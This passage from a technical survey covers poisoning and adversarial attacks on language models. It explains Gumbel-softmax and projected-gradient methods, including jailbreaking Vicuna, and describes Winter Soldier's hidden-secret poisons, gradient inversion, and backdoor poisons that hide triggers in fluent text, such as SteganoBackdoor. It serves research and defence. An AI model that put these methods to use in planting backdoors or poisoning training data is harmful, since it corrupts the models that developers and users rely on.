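Mixtures don't help with the 20 positions that should add up to 12. The solution, 0.6 at every position, was already a mixture of 60% of one token and 40% of the other, and rounding still changed the total from 12 to 20.

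### A mixture can work when its tokens don't

In the worked example, a poison with embedding $(a, b)$ has an adversarial loss of $-(1-a)b$. The poison works only if the model gets it wrong and it resembles the target. Token B, at $(1, 2)$, resembles the target, but the model already scores it correctly. The model gets a new token F, at $(-1, 0)$, badly wrong, but F has nothing in common with the target. Training on either token leaves the target's score unchanged, so both have a loss of 0.

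An even mixture of B and F lies at $(0, 1)$. The model gets this vector wrong, the vector resembles the target, and the loss is −1. An attacker with only these two tokens would follow the gradient to the even mixture and stay there, although neither token works as a poison.

If B's share is $t$, the mixture has a loss of $-4t(1-t)$, while tokens drawn with those probabilities always have a loss of 0. The relaxation is therefore wrong by $4t(1-t)$, which is 1 for an even mixture, 0.36 when one token has 90% of the weight and 0.04 when it has 99%. In general, the loss of an average embedding equals the average loss of the tokens only if the loss is linear between them.

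The weights can also be a poor guide to which token to choose. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and averaging their embeddings by weight gives a vector of only 768 numbers. Many different mixtures can therefore produce the same vector, and the model gives the same output for all of them.

Real models can treat a mixture as something new. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, 2025) blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked for the most common colour of the result. For part of the range between the two words, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" instead of red or yellow. Green is a plausible colour for an apple, but it isn't halfway between red and yellow.

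Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found less blending in models that reason by feeding a mixture of likely next tokens back into themselves. The models' predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the most probable token alone. When Wu and colleagues mixed two tokens 60 to 40, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the weaker one faded.

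If models always did this, choosing the token with the most weight would lose little. But those mixtures came from the models' own predictions, while an attacker's optimiser searches for mixtures with an unusual effect. Neither experiment trained a model on mixtures, so neither shows how blending affects poisons.

### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

An attacker can reduce the error by optimising with mixtures that are close to single tokens. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced the most common way to do this. The attacker keeps a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for every token $j$ at every position $i$, and computes the weights as

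$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}, \qquad g_{ij} = -\log(-\log u_{ij}),$$

where each $u_{ij}$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and $T$ is the temperature.

The noise $g_{ij}$ follows a Gumbel distribution, so if the attacker adds it to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that an ordinary softmax of the scores would give it. But this choice gives no useful gradient, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the chosen token the same. The formula therefore replaces the choice with a smooth version that gives most of the weight to the token with the highest total, and the temperature controls how much.

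Suppose there are only two tokens, and their scores after the noise are 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Weights of the two tokens | Rise in the first weight per unit rise in its score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% and 48% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 73% and 27% | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% and 0.005% | 0.0005 |

At a temperature of $T = 0.1$, the mixture is practically a single token, so the relaxation is accurate. But the attacker changes the weights through the scores, and at this temperature the weights hardly change when the scores do. For two tokens with weights $t$ and $1-t$, the derivative of a token's weight with respect to its score is $t(1-t)/T$. The error in the example with B and F was $4t(1-t)$. Both contain the factor $t(1-t)$, so pushing the mixture towards one token shrinks the gradient along with the error.

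*GSQ* (2026), a method for compressing language models, uses the same relaxation and runs into this problem. As the temperature falls, the scores tend to stall before they reach a clear choice.

When the noise makes the two scores almost equal, the response is about $1/(4T)$, or 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. At low temperatures, the attacker therefore gets almost no signal from most draws and a very large one from a few. Jang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between samples that are close to real choices and gradients with low variance. They recommend starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature too quickly badly damages the results.

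### Fooling text transformers with Gumbel-softmax

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) used Gumbel-softmax to fool transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already used the Gumbel trick against older kinds of text network.

Guo and colleagues attacked trained classifiers. They started from a text that the classifier labelled correctly and adjusted the token scores to make a wrong answer more likely, averaging the gradient over several noisy samples at each step. Because a low loss on mixtures of tokens doesn't guarantee that real tokens will work, they then drew up to 100 texts from the final distribution, stopping at the first one that fooled the classifier.

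Guo and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy to less than 10% in nearly all of their tests. For example, the accuracy of a BERT model that sorts news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attack still worked after they converted the tokens to text and back, which changed about 2% of the tokens.

Their results show that Gumbel-softmax can find real texts, at least when one success in 100 draws is enough. An attacker can check a draw by running the classifier once, but checking a poison example takes at least a simulated training step.

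### Adjusting the weights directly

Even at a low temperature, the attacker's distribution may not settle on one token. Each noisy sample is close to a single token, but the next may be close to a different one. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) therefore drops the scores and the noise, and optimises the token weights directly.

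The allowed weights form a shape called the probability simplex. For three tokens, it is a triangle with a token at each corner and the mixtures in between. A gradient step usually leads outside the simplex, so the method then moves to the nearest point in it. It does this by subtracting the same number from every weight and replacing any negative result with 0. If a step produces 0.9, 0.4 and 0, subtracting 0.15 gives 0.75, 0.25 and -0.15, and the last weight is set to 0. Many weights become exactly zero, which never happens with a softmax.

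Geisler and colleagues also limit how evenly the weight may be spread. They measure the spread with the Gini index,

$$S(\pi) = 1 - \sum_{j} \pi_j^2,$$

which is 0 for a single token, 0.18 for a 90–10 mixture and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. If the index is too high, the method pushes the weights away from an even mixture and towards the corners. In the example with B and F, the relaxation's error is exactly twice the Gini index, so a limit on the index would also limit the error.

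After every step, the method takes the token with the most weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting real text, and saves the best text so far. If it goes too long without an improvement, it restarts from that text.

Geisler and colleagues tested this on jailbreaking, which means getting a chat model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Within 60 seconds per request, their method succeeded 87% of the time on the 2023 model Vicuna, compared with 83% for GCG, the token-flip search, and 40% for Guo and colleagues' Gumbel-softmax method. Their method ran about 28 steps a second, while GCG ran one every three seconds. With only 100 requests, the four-point lead over GCG could be due to chance, but the 47-point lead over the Gumbel-softmax method is too large for that.

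The limit on the Gini index seems to have contributed little. Adding it lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. Most of the improvement came from working with the weights directly.

Geisler and colleagues concluded that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures. In one example, their method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10, which still leaves $10^{20}$ combinations for a 20-token text. The method sometimes took many steps to find a better real text. It also depends on testing a real text at every step, which would be much slower for a poisoner.

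Later methods also keep the token weights on the simplex. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) rescales the weights to add up to 1 instead of subtracting from them. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses projected gradient descent to edit training documents.

### A secret that survives pre-training

*Winter Soldier* applies Gumbel-softmax to poisoning, for a defensive purpose. The owner of a data set wants to find out later whether a developer trained a language model on it. The owner could hide a random string, known as a canary, in the data and check whether the model can complete it. But the developer can delete repeated strings, or block the model from reproducing its training data word for word. The owner therefore teaches the model a secret that never appears in the data, in four steps:

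1. Choose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of 1, 5 or 10 random tokens. Convert the prompt to text and back, so that the developer's tokeniser will produce the same tokens.
2. Train a language model on clean data, and compute the gradient that would teach it to give the response after the prompt.
3. Optimise the token scores of a poison text until training on that text would push the parameters in nearly the same direction.
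4. Draw actual tokens from the resulting distributions, convert them to text, and scatter copies through the data set.

The third step is gradient matching with mixtures in place of pixels. If $x^{(s)}$ is the secret prompt, $y^{(s)}$ the response and $\Psi$ the scores, the owner solves

$$\max_{\Psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{GS}(\Psi)} \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}\big),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi)\Big),$$

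where $\mathrm{GS}(\Psi)$ means weights drawn with Gumbel-softmax. The second gradient covers the whole poison text, because a model in pre-training learns to predict every token it reads.

To test the poisons, the researchers trained new models from different random starting points. The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and were trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of these tokens were poison, so even the largest model was trained on fewer than 500,000 poison tokens.

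The researchers then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions. A model that had never trained on the data would list a random token there with probability $\ell/V$. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, that is roughly 1 in 2,500 for the top 20. If $k$ of the $n$ response tokens make the list, the probability that an innocent model would do at least as well is

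$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{i} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-i}.$$

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secrets and five response tokens each, this came to about $10^{-55}$. The formula gives that figure when 17 of the 20 response tokens are among the model's 19 most likely predictions. Such a small value is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poisoned data, but the effect on the model is less extreme, because a model would rarely write a token that it ranks fifteenth.

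The p-value also depends on the choice of test. Another test in the same comparison, which measures how unusual the model's loss on a secret is, gave about $10^{-15}$.

### Comparison with inserting the secret

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared three kinds of poison on the 360-million-parameter model, using four secrets that each had a one-token response. Poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens. Inserting the secrets themselves as canaries worked best. The optimised texts reached p-values as low as $10^{-14}$. The third kind consisted of random tokens, except for one token from the secret prompt and one from the response, both in their original positions. These texts never did better than about $10^{-4}$, so putting pairs of secret tokens together isn't enough to match the optimised texts.

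However, the optimised texts contain words from the secret. The published sample repeats several of them, including the last two side by side, although the full sequence never appears. These texts aren't no-overlap poisons by the standard of Wallace and colleagues' film experiment. A useful extra control would be to insert the same repeated words into ordinary text without optimisation.

### Other model sizes and tokenisers

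The data owner may not know how large the developer's model will be, so the researchers crafted poisons with each of the three model sizes and tested them on all three. On the smallest model, the p-values were about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ for poisons crafted with a model of the same size, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for those crafted with the middle size and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for those crafted with the largest.

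With four one-token secrets, scored on the model's top ten predictions, these values correspond to one, two and three successes out of four. The poisons transfer between model sizes, but the evidence that larger models make better poisons is only one extra secret each time. A second finding, that larger models are more easily poisoned, is consistent with the much stronger result for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

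The three sizes share a design and a tokeniser. The method assumes that the owner knows both, and the researchers didn't test other tokenisers. A different tokeniser would split the poison texts into different tokens, with embeddings that the owner never optimised. The owner also needs enough computing power to train a language model before crafting the poison texts. On one graphics processor, training took 8 hours for the smallest model and 128 hours for the largest.

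### What the result settles

*Winter Soldier* shows that such poisons can survive pre-training, although there were good reasons to expect this attack to fail. Rounding had ruined optimised training examples for BERT. The owner also matches gradients on a single trained model, while the developer's model starts from random parameters and reads billions of other tokens. The poison didn't noticeably change the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

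The method probably succeeds partly because the owner doesn't need any single text to be very good. The comparison with canaries used 32 poison texts for each secret. If drawing real tokens disturbs each text's gradient in an independent random direction, averaging the 32 gradients makes the disturbance nearly six times smaller but keeps the part that points towards the secret. Ordinary text also interferes little with learning the secret, because it contains nothing that resembles 256 random tokens.

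Training a model to give a random response to a random prompt is useful for tracing data, but it doesn't show that the method can install behaviour anyone would want in normal use. An attacker who wanted to change how favourably a model describes a film, for example, would have to outweigh the rest of the data about films. The result also doesn't show that the poisons can be fluent, since most of the texts are incoherent and a simple quality filter catches them all.

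### When a matching text is known to exist

In gradient inversion, an attacker also searches for text with a particular gradient, but the search often succeeds almost completely. The setting is federated learning, a form of shared training in which participants send in gradients but keep their data private. A curious server receives the gradient of a private text $x^*$ and tries to recover the text by solving

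$$\min_{x} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x;\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \ell(x^*;\theta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two gradients. The objective is nearly the same as the one in *Winter Soldier*, and many attacks also optimise embeddings and convert them to tokens afterwards.

The server knows that zero loss is achievable, because the private text consists of real tokens and its gradient matches the target exactly. If the server finds a text with almost no loss, it has very probably found the private text. A poisoner also has a target gradient, but can't use the text that produces it and has to find other texts with a similar effect. If the best gradient match so far has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the poisoner can't tell whether a better one exists.

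The server can also recover the text piece by piece. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use the fact that the gradient of certain weight matrices in a transformer has the form

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}, \qquad Q = ZW,$$

where each row of $Z$ is the model's internal representation of one token. Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of those representations. If the batch has fewer tokens than each representation has numbers, the columns cover only a small part of the space, and a token that isn't in the text will almost certainly fall outside it.

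An earlier attack, DAGER, uses this to test candidate tokens one by one, which is far quicker than testing whole texts. But even a little noise in the gradient makes the test unreliable. *TIGER* instead starts with free vectors and moves them towards the part of the space that the gradient reveals. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the two methods did about equally well with clean gradients. When participants added noise to protect their privacy, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while *TIGER* still scored above 70% on a measure of how many words match the original.

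Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that continuous optimisation finds many of the right tokens in BERT-style models but often puts them in the wrong order, because a token's embedding affects the gradient more than its position does. They alternate between optimising vectors and searching for a better order, and recover up to 92.9% of the private text.

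These attacks show that a continuous search can end at real tokens when the gradient points to them. A poisoner can't use the technique directly, because running gradient inversion on the poisoner's target gradient would return the secret itself, or the mislabelled sentence about the film, which is the text the poisoner has to keep out of the data.

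## What do fluency, meaning and label requirements rule out?

Victims may check their training data before using it. They might read a sample, run a filter that discards garbled text, or search for a phrase that the model mishandles. To pass these checks, a poison must do more than produce a useful gradient, and the extra requirements constrain a text attacker far more than an image attacker.

### One limit for images, several tests for text

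An image attacker can meet all the requirements by changing no brightness value by more than 8 levels out of 255. People rarely notice changes that small, and a picture of a bird still shows a bird, so its label is still correct.

Text has no equivalent of an image change too small to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a reader can always tell two different texts apart. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't help much, because changing one word can ruin a sentence. *Make Text Unlearnable* gives the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you".

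A text attacker needs to check that the poison is grammatical, sounds natural, and means roughly what the original text meant. Its label should look correct to anyone who reads it. If the attacker wants to conceal a trigger phrase, they must also check that the poison doesn't contain it.

Only the last test is easy to automate, because a program only has to compare two lists of tokens. A program that could always tell whether a label is correct would already be the classifier the victim is trying to train. Attackers who want correct labels usually start from a correctly labelled text, preserve its meaning, and assume the label stays correct.

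Changing a word can change the correct label even when the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. A change in meaning can also leave the label intact. A sentence about enjoying a tennis match is still positive if "tennis" becomes "football".

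The requirements can also conflict. Wallace and colleagues' no-overlap search starts with a complaint about a particular film and removes the film's title, so the result can't keep the original meaning.

### How researchers test a text

*Perplexity* is the usual test of fluency. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big),$$

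where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens. Some papers leave out the exponential and still call the result perplexity, so a value of 5 can mean very predictable text in one paper and fairly unusual text in another.

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, and plenty of genuine text is unusual. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to measure perplexity and found an average of 188 for news stories and 1,226 for tweets. A perplexity limit set for news would reject many ordinary tweets.

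*Sentence similarity* is the usual test of whether an edit preserves meaning. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector, and the attacker requires the cosine between the old and new vectors to exceed a threshold. These scores agree fairly well with human ratings on standard benchmarks, but they tend to be higher for sentences that keep most of their words. Gan and colleagues found that film reviews with a meaningless rare word inserted scored 95 out of 100 on one such measure, while reviews with several words replaced by near-synonyms scored 89.

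*Synonym lists* limit in advance which words can replace each word. One way to build a list is to take a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary embeddings place words that appear in similar contexts close together, which can include opposites, so many attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings that push antonyms apart. Another way is to blank out the word and have a language model predict replacements, but a word that fits the gap may mean something else. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, "developing" nations became "developed" nations.

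*Grammar checkers* apply thousands of hand-written rules, which catch errors such as a plural noun after "a" but can miss nonsense. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a few optimised tokens to the end of film reviews. Microsoft Editor found 0.63 grammar errors per 100 words in the altered reviews and 0.62 in the originals, although it found many more spelling errors in the altered ones.

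Human judges are the most reliable test if researchers ask them the right question. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, so they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also has people label the unaltered texts, since people sometimes disagree with the official labels on those too. Human judges are too slow for a search that tests thousands of candidates, so researchers mostly use them to set thresholds or grade the finished texts.

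### What honest thresholds cost

Morris and colleagues had human judges rate two attacks that fool a trained classifier by swapping words for synonyms, supposedly without changing the meaning. On a scale where 4 meant that a judge agreed the meaning was the same, the average ratings were 3.3 for one attack, TextFooler, and 2.7 for the other. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which was arguably the correct label for the new text.

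TextFooler accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's. Based on the judges' answers, Morris and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9 and set one of 0.98 for whole sentences. They reran the attack with these thresholds and a grammar checker, then tried it without the stricter word threshold.

| Task | Success with the original thresholds | Success with the stricter tests | Stricter tests without the word threshold |
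|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

Most of the attack's success had therefore come from swaps that changed the meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points on every task, probably because very close synonyms rarely break the grammar.

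A more thorough search barely raised the attack's success rate. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's quick search, which changes one word after another, with a genetic algorithm, which builds new sentences from the best ones so far. Under the stricter tests, the genetic algorithm queried the classifier about 160 times as often and raised success on one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 12.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most reviews may have had no set of close synonyms that would fool the classifier.

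These attacks fooled an already trained classifier, the 2018 model BERT. A poisoner has one advantage over such an attacker, the choice of starting text. An attacker who wants a particular review misclassified has to work with that review, but a poisoner can try thousands of sentences and keep those that need the least alteration.

### How many sentences are left?

A 20-token text can take about $10^{94}$ forms if any token may stand in any position. Suppose instead that each position allows only the original word and five synonyms. The number of possible texts is then

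$$6^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{15}.$$

The synonym rule leaves only about one in $10^{78}$ of the possible texts. Words such as "the" and "of" have no useful synonyms. If only half of the 20 words can be replaced, about 60 million texts remain, including any whose synonyms don't fit together.

The number of single swaps falls from about a million to 100. The attacker can then test every swap exactly and has little need for a gradient to shortlist them. But 100 swaps are much less likely to include one that pushes the parameters in the right direction.

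Fluency alone rules out much less. As a rough guide, if a language model has an average perplexity of $P$ on a kind of text, there are about $P^n$ texts of $n$ tokens to which it assigns roughly equal probability. Figures from He and colleagues correspond to a perplexity of about 11 for news and 240 for film reviews, which gives roughly $10^{21}$ fluent news texts of 20 tokens and $10^{48}$ reviews. These are probably overestimates, because an imperfect model has a higher perplexity than a perfect one would. Even so, there are far more fluent texts than any search could try, and the attacker's difficulty is getting from one to another.

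### Dead ends between good sentences

The images allowed by a pixel budget form a box with no gaps, so if two altered images are within the budget, every image on the straight line between them is too.

Acceptable sentences are scattered among unacceptable ones. Suppose an attacker starts with "this film is dull", and "these films are dull" would make a better poison. Three words have to change, and all six versions in between, such as "these film is dull" and "this films are dull", are ungrammatical. A search that changes one word at a time and rejects every ungrammatical sentence can't make these three changes in any order.

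The same problem arises with names and set phrases. Replacing one film title with another could give a fluent sentence, but a search that changes one token at a time has to pass through mixtures of the two titles.

The search can penalise bad grammar instead of forbidding it. It can then pass through an ungrammatical sentence to reach a grammatical one if the first swap improves the attack by more than the penalty, but a swap that helps only after two more will still score badly. Changing three tokens at once avoids this problem, but a 20-token text has about $10^{17}$ possible three-token changes. Other methods combine partly altered sentences, as genetic algorithms do, or have a language model rewrite the whole sentence.

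### How visible are poisons made without these limits?

Wallace and colleagues didn't try to keep the text fluent in their search. To test whether a victim could find the resulting poisons, they ranked the 6,970 full sentences in the sentiment data from highest to lowest perplexity. On average across the three trigger phrases, the top 622 sentences included only 18 of the 50 poisons.

The 622 sentences included 18 of the 50 poisons, about four times as many as a random sample of the same size would contain, but that is a poor result for a filter. A victim who deleted all 622 would lose 604 genuine examples and leave 32 poisons in the data. Many of the genuine sentences were unusual too, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

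A victim who has discovered the trigger phrase can do better. Wallace and colleagues took test sentences that contained the phrase and were misclassified by the poisoned model. They then ranked the training examples by how close the model's internal representation of each was to that of the nearest such sentence. Checking the examples in this order found 42 of the 50 poisons, but only after 1,555 examples, or 22% of the data. Anyone who read the examples would have a further clue, because the poisons are complaints labelled as positive reviews.

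The poisons in *Winter Soldier*, which taught language models a secret that never appeared in their training data, were much easier to find. An off-the-shelf classifier that rates the quality of web text put all of them in its lowest category. The paper doesn't report how much ordinary text the classifier would also reject, so it's unclear whether it would be a practical filter.

*Winter Soldier* also gives an average perplexity of 8.6 for its poisons, with a minimum of 6.2, but doesn't state the scale. These figures are almost certainly logarithms. On the ordinary scale, 8.6 would make the poisons more predictable than the news stories in He and colleagues' tests, but the published sample is gibberish. If the figures are natural logarithms, 8.6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5,400 and 6.2 to about 490.

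The two kinds of poison fared so differently partly because the searches replaced different amounts of text. Wallace and colleagues' search only had to remove the title and could leave the complaint around it alone, while *Winter Soldier* optimised every token. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so the fluent part of a sentence offsets the garbled part. For example, if 13 tokens have the log-perplexity of an ordinary film review, about 5.5, and 7 have the 8.6 of the *Winter Soldier* poisons, the average is only 6.6, which is within the range of many genuine reviews.

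Length also matters, because an average over 256 tokens varies about 3.6 times less than an average over 20 if the tokens vary independently. The *Winter Soldier* poisons are hundreds of tokens long, so fewer of them look normal by chance. *Winter Soldier* also hid its poisons among educational web pages and synthetic textbooks, which are cleaner than fragments of film reviews.

### A genetic search for correctly labelled poisons

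Gan and colleagues built the requirements into the search. Their attack makes a classifier mislabel one chosen sentence without any trigger phrase, using poisons that have correct labels. It adapts feature collision, the method that Shafahi and colleagues used on images. If $h(x)$ is BERT's internal representation of a text, $x_t$ the target sentence and $x$ an ordinary training sentence from the class the attacker wants, the search looks for

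$$\min_{x'} \; \|h(x') - h(x_t)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \ge \delta, \;\; \mathrm{ppl}(x') \le \epsilon.$$

The minimum similarity and maximum perplexity take the place of the image version's penalty on pixel changes.

The attack starts with the 300 suitable training sentences closest to the target. For each word, a language model proposes up to 60 replacements that fit the context, and a filter removes antonyms. A 20-word sentence with 60 options per word has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ possible versions, so Gan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It makes a set of sentences with one replacement each, then repeatedly picks two, favouring those close to the target, and combines them by choosing each word at random from one or the other. The new sentence can differ from either of the two in several words at once, which helps the search escape local optima.

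Gan and colleagues argue that the sentences stay grammatical because every word comes from the list for its position. But the language model selected each list to fit the original neighbouring words, so two replacements that are fine separately may not go together, as with "these" and "film" in "these film is dull".

The attack succeeded 98% of the time on film reviews, where about 40 poisons were enough. Its success rate was 99% for detecting offensive tweets and 93% for sorting news. The film review poisons had an average perplexity of 213, slightly lower than the 235 of genuine reviews, so a perplexity filter could not pick them out.

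The evidence from human readers is more mixed, because they found the poisons hard to recognise but still did better than chance. Three people tried to pick out 40 poisons among 160 clean texts. On a combined accuracy measure where random guessing would give about 45, they scored 57 for film reviews and 68 for news, compared with more than 80 for poisons with rare words.

Three people also checked the labels of 300 examples from the film data and judged all of them correct. However, Gan and colleagues partly attribute this result to the small number of poisons, which suggests that the 300 examples came from the whole training set. Poisons made up about 0.7% of that set, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about two.

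A bigger limitation is that the victim kept BERT fixed and trained only the layer on top. On images, single feature-collision poisons worked only in that setting. Gan and colleagues' result shows that a search can find fluent, correctly labelled sentences with a chosen internal representation, but not that these sentences would still work if the whole model were trained on them.

### Synonyms can do as much damage as gibberish

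He et al. compared a strict limit on text changes with looser ones in attacks on in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The attacker alters the examples to move the model's internal representations as far as possible from their normal values. He et al. allowed five changes per example and tried replacing words with synonyms, replacing single characters, and adding tokens at the end.

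| Changes to the examples | Accuracy on film reviews | Log-perplexity of the examples | Errors per 100 words (Grammarly) | Accuracy after GPT-4 paraphrases the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 5.5 | 4.9 | 83.1% |
| Synonyms | 18.5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 52.1% |
| Characters | 26.8% | 7.5 | 10.3 | 60.2% |
| Added tokens | 20.4% | 7.8 | 12.0 | 80.2% |

The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and every example in its prompt was poisoned. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the model was giving either the opposite answer or no valid answer.

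Restricting the attacker to synonyms does not seem to have weakened the attack. Synonyms were the least visible change, but they did the most damage. They were also the hardest to undo by paraphrasing, because a paraphrase drops stray tokens at the end of a text but keeps the meaning of the new words.

The restriction was fairly loose, though. The synonyms were nearest neighbours in ordinary word embeddings, and these neighbours can differ in meaning or even be opposites, so some altered reviews may no longer have matched their labels. Such mismatches can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because giving the examples random labels lowered it only to 82.1%.

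The attacker also had an easy goal, because many different changes can disturb a model's representations. A search among the permitted synonyms has a good chance of finding one. A poisoner who needs a specific change in the parameters has far fewer solutions. The attack was weaker on GPT-4, a more capable model, where the same synonym swaps lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.1% to 81.5%.

### When the search finds a shortcut

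People who alter their writing to stop companies from training on it face similar requirements, because the text still has to be worth reading. The definition of an unlearnable data set in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) requires that the altered texts mean the same as the originals and that a model trained on them fail on new examples.

*Make Text Unlearnable* limits each text to one word swap and requires the new word to be similar to the original. This was workable on film reviews, which average 19 words. On news stories and encyclopedia passages, the search had so much trouble finding an acceptable word that the paper drops the similarity requirement, arguing that one word is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text. Even without the requirement, a single round of substitutions took about 4 hours for 3,200 news stories.

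In the first round of the search, each news category had five words that accounted for at least 91% of its substitutions, and no two categories shared any of these words. A model could learn to recognise the category from these words and ignore the rest of the story. The first round used a network with random parameters, and its substitutions worked better than those from the last round.

The researchers concluded that the computationally intensive optimisation might be unnecessary, and that people could add such markers by hand. Doing so is convenient for someone protecting their own writing, but a few words that each appear in only one category should also be easy to find and delete. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a later method, ExpShield, that hides its changes from readers so that the text stays readable.

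Poisoning with a marker word was much easier than making a no-overlap poison. Almost any word can serve as a marker if it appears consistently with one label. The exact wording matters for a no-overlap poison, which must change a model's predictions about a film without naming the film.

### A fluent poison that hides its trigger

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) addresses how to hide a trigger phrase in fluent text, a problem Wallace and colleagues had left open. Its objective combines three measures: how much a simulated training step on the poison strengthens the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, the poison's perplexity, and how closely the poison's tokens resemble the trigger's. The search still uses token flips and tests a shortlist exactly.

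Xue and colleagues report high success rates on 18 models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, with poisons making up less than 1% of the training data. Starting from the same 50 sentences, their method produced poisons that worked about as well as ones that name the trigger, and better than those from Wallace and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that a poison can be both fluent and concealed.

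The attacker has to know the victim's tokeniser. Poisons made for one Qwen model succeeded 97% of the time on a larger Qwen model with the same tokeniser, but only 8% of the time on a Llama model with a different one. Even a shared tokeniser may not be enough. Poisons made for the base version of RoBERTa succeeded only 5.6% of the time on the large version, which uses the same tokeniser. All the tests involved fine-tuning models to classify text, so they don't show whether the method could change what a model writes.

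The labels are also wrong. Each poison starts as a sentence that plainly contradicts its label, such as a negative review marked positive, and the search has no term to correct this. A careful reader could notice the mismatch without knowing the trigger. Gan and colleagues' poisons have labels that look right, but each attack affects only one known sentence. The poisons of Xue and colleagues affect any sentence that contains the trigger but need false labels. Neither attack produces fluent, correctly labelled text that changes how a model responds to a phrase the text never mentions.

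## How much of the gap between images and text comes from discreteness?

The image and text attacks described so far used different methods, models and goals, so comparing Geiping and colleagues' 80% with Wallace and colleagues' 49% doesn't show how much harm discreteness does. A fairer test applies one method to both kinds of data. Rosser and colleagues did this in 2026 with Infusion, which they tried on photographs, a small transformer that encrypts text, and a language model that writes children's stories. It worked on the photographs but barely worked on the other two. However, the encryption attack never had to turn its edits into real tokens, so discreteness can't be the whole explanation.

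### How Infusion chooses and edits examples

The attacker starts with a trained model and a number $f(\theta)$ that is high when the model behaves as the attacker wants. Infusion uses influence functions to choose which existing training examples to edit and to compute the edits, and it adds no new examples.

Each training example $z$ has a score:

$$s(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

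As before, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score estimates how $f$ would change if the example counted for slightly more in training. Infusion edits the 100 examples with the most negative scores, which do the most to keep $f$ low. On images, editing these examples produced much stronger attacks than editing 100 random examples or the 100 with the highest scores.

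Rosser and colleagues compute the edits with Koh and Liang's formula for the effect of a small change to a training example, replacing the loss on a test example with $f$. The attacker then edits each example in small, limited steps that raise the estimated $f$.

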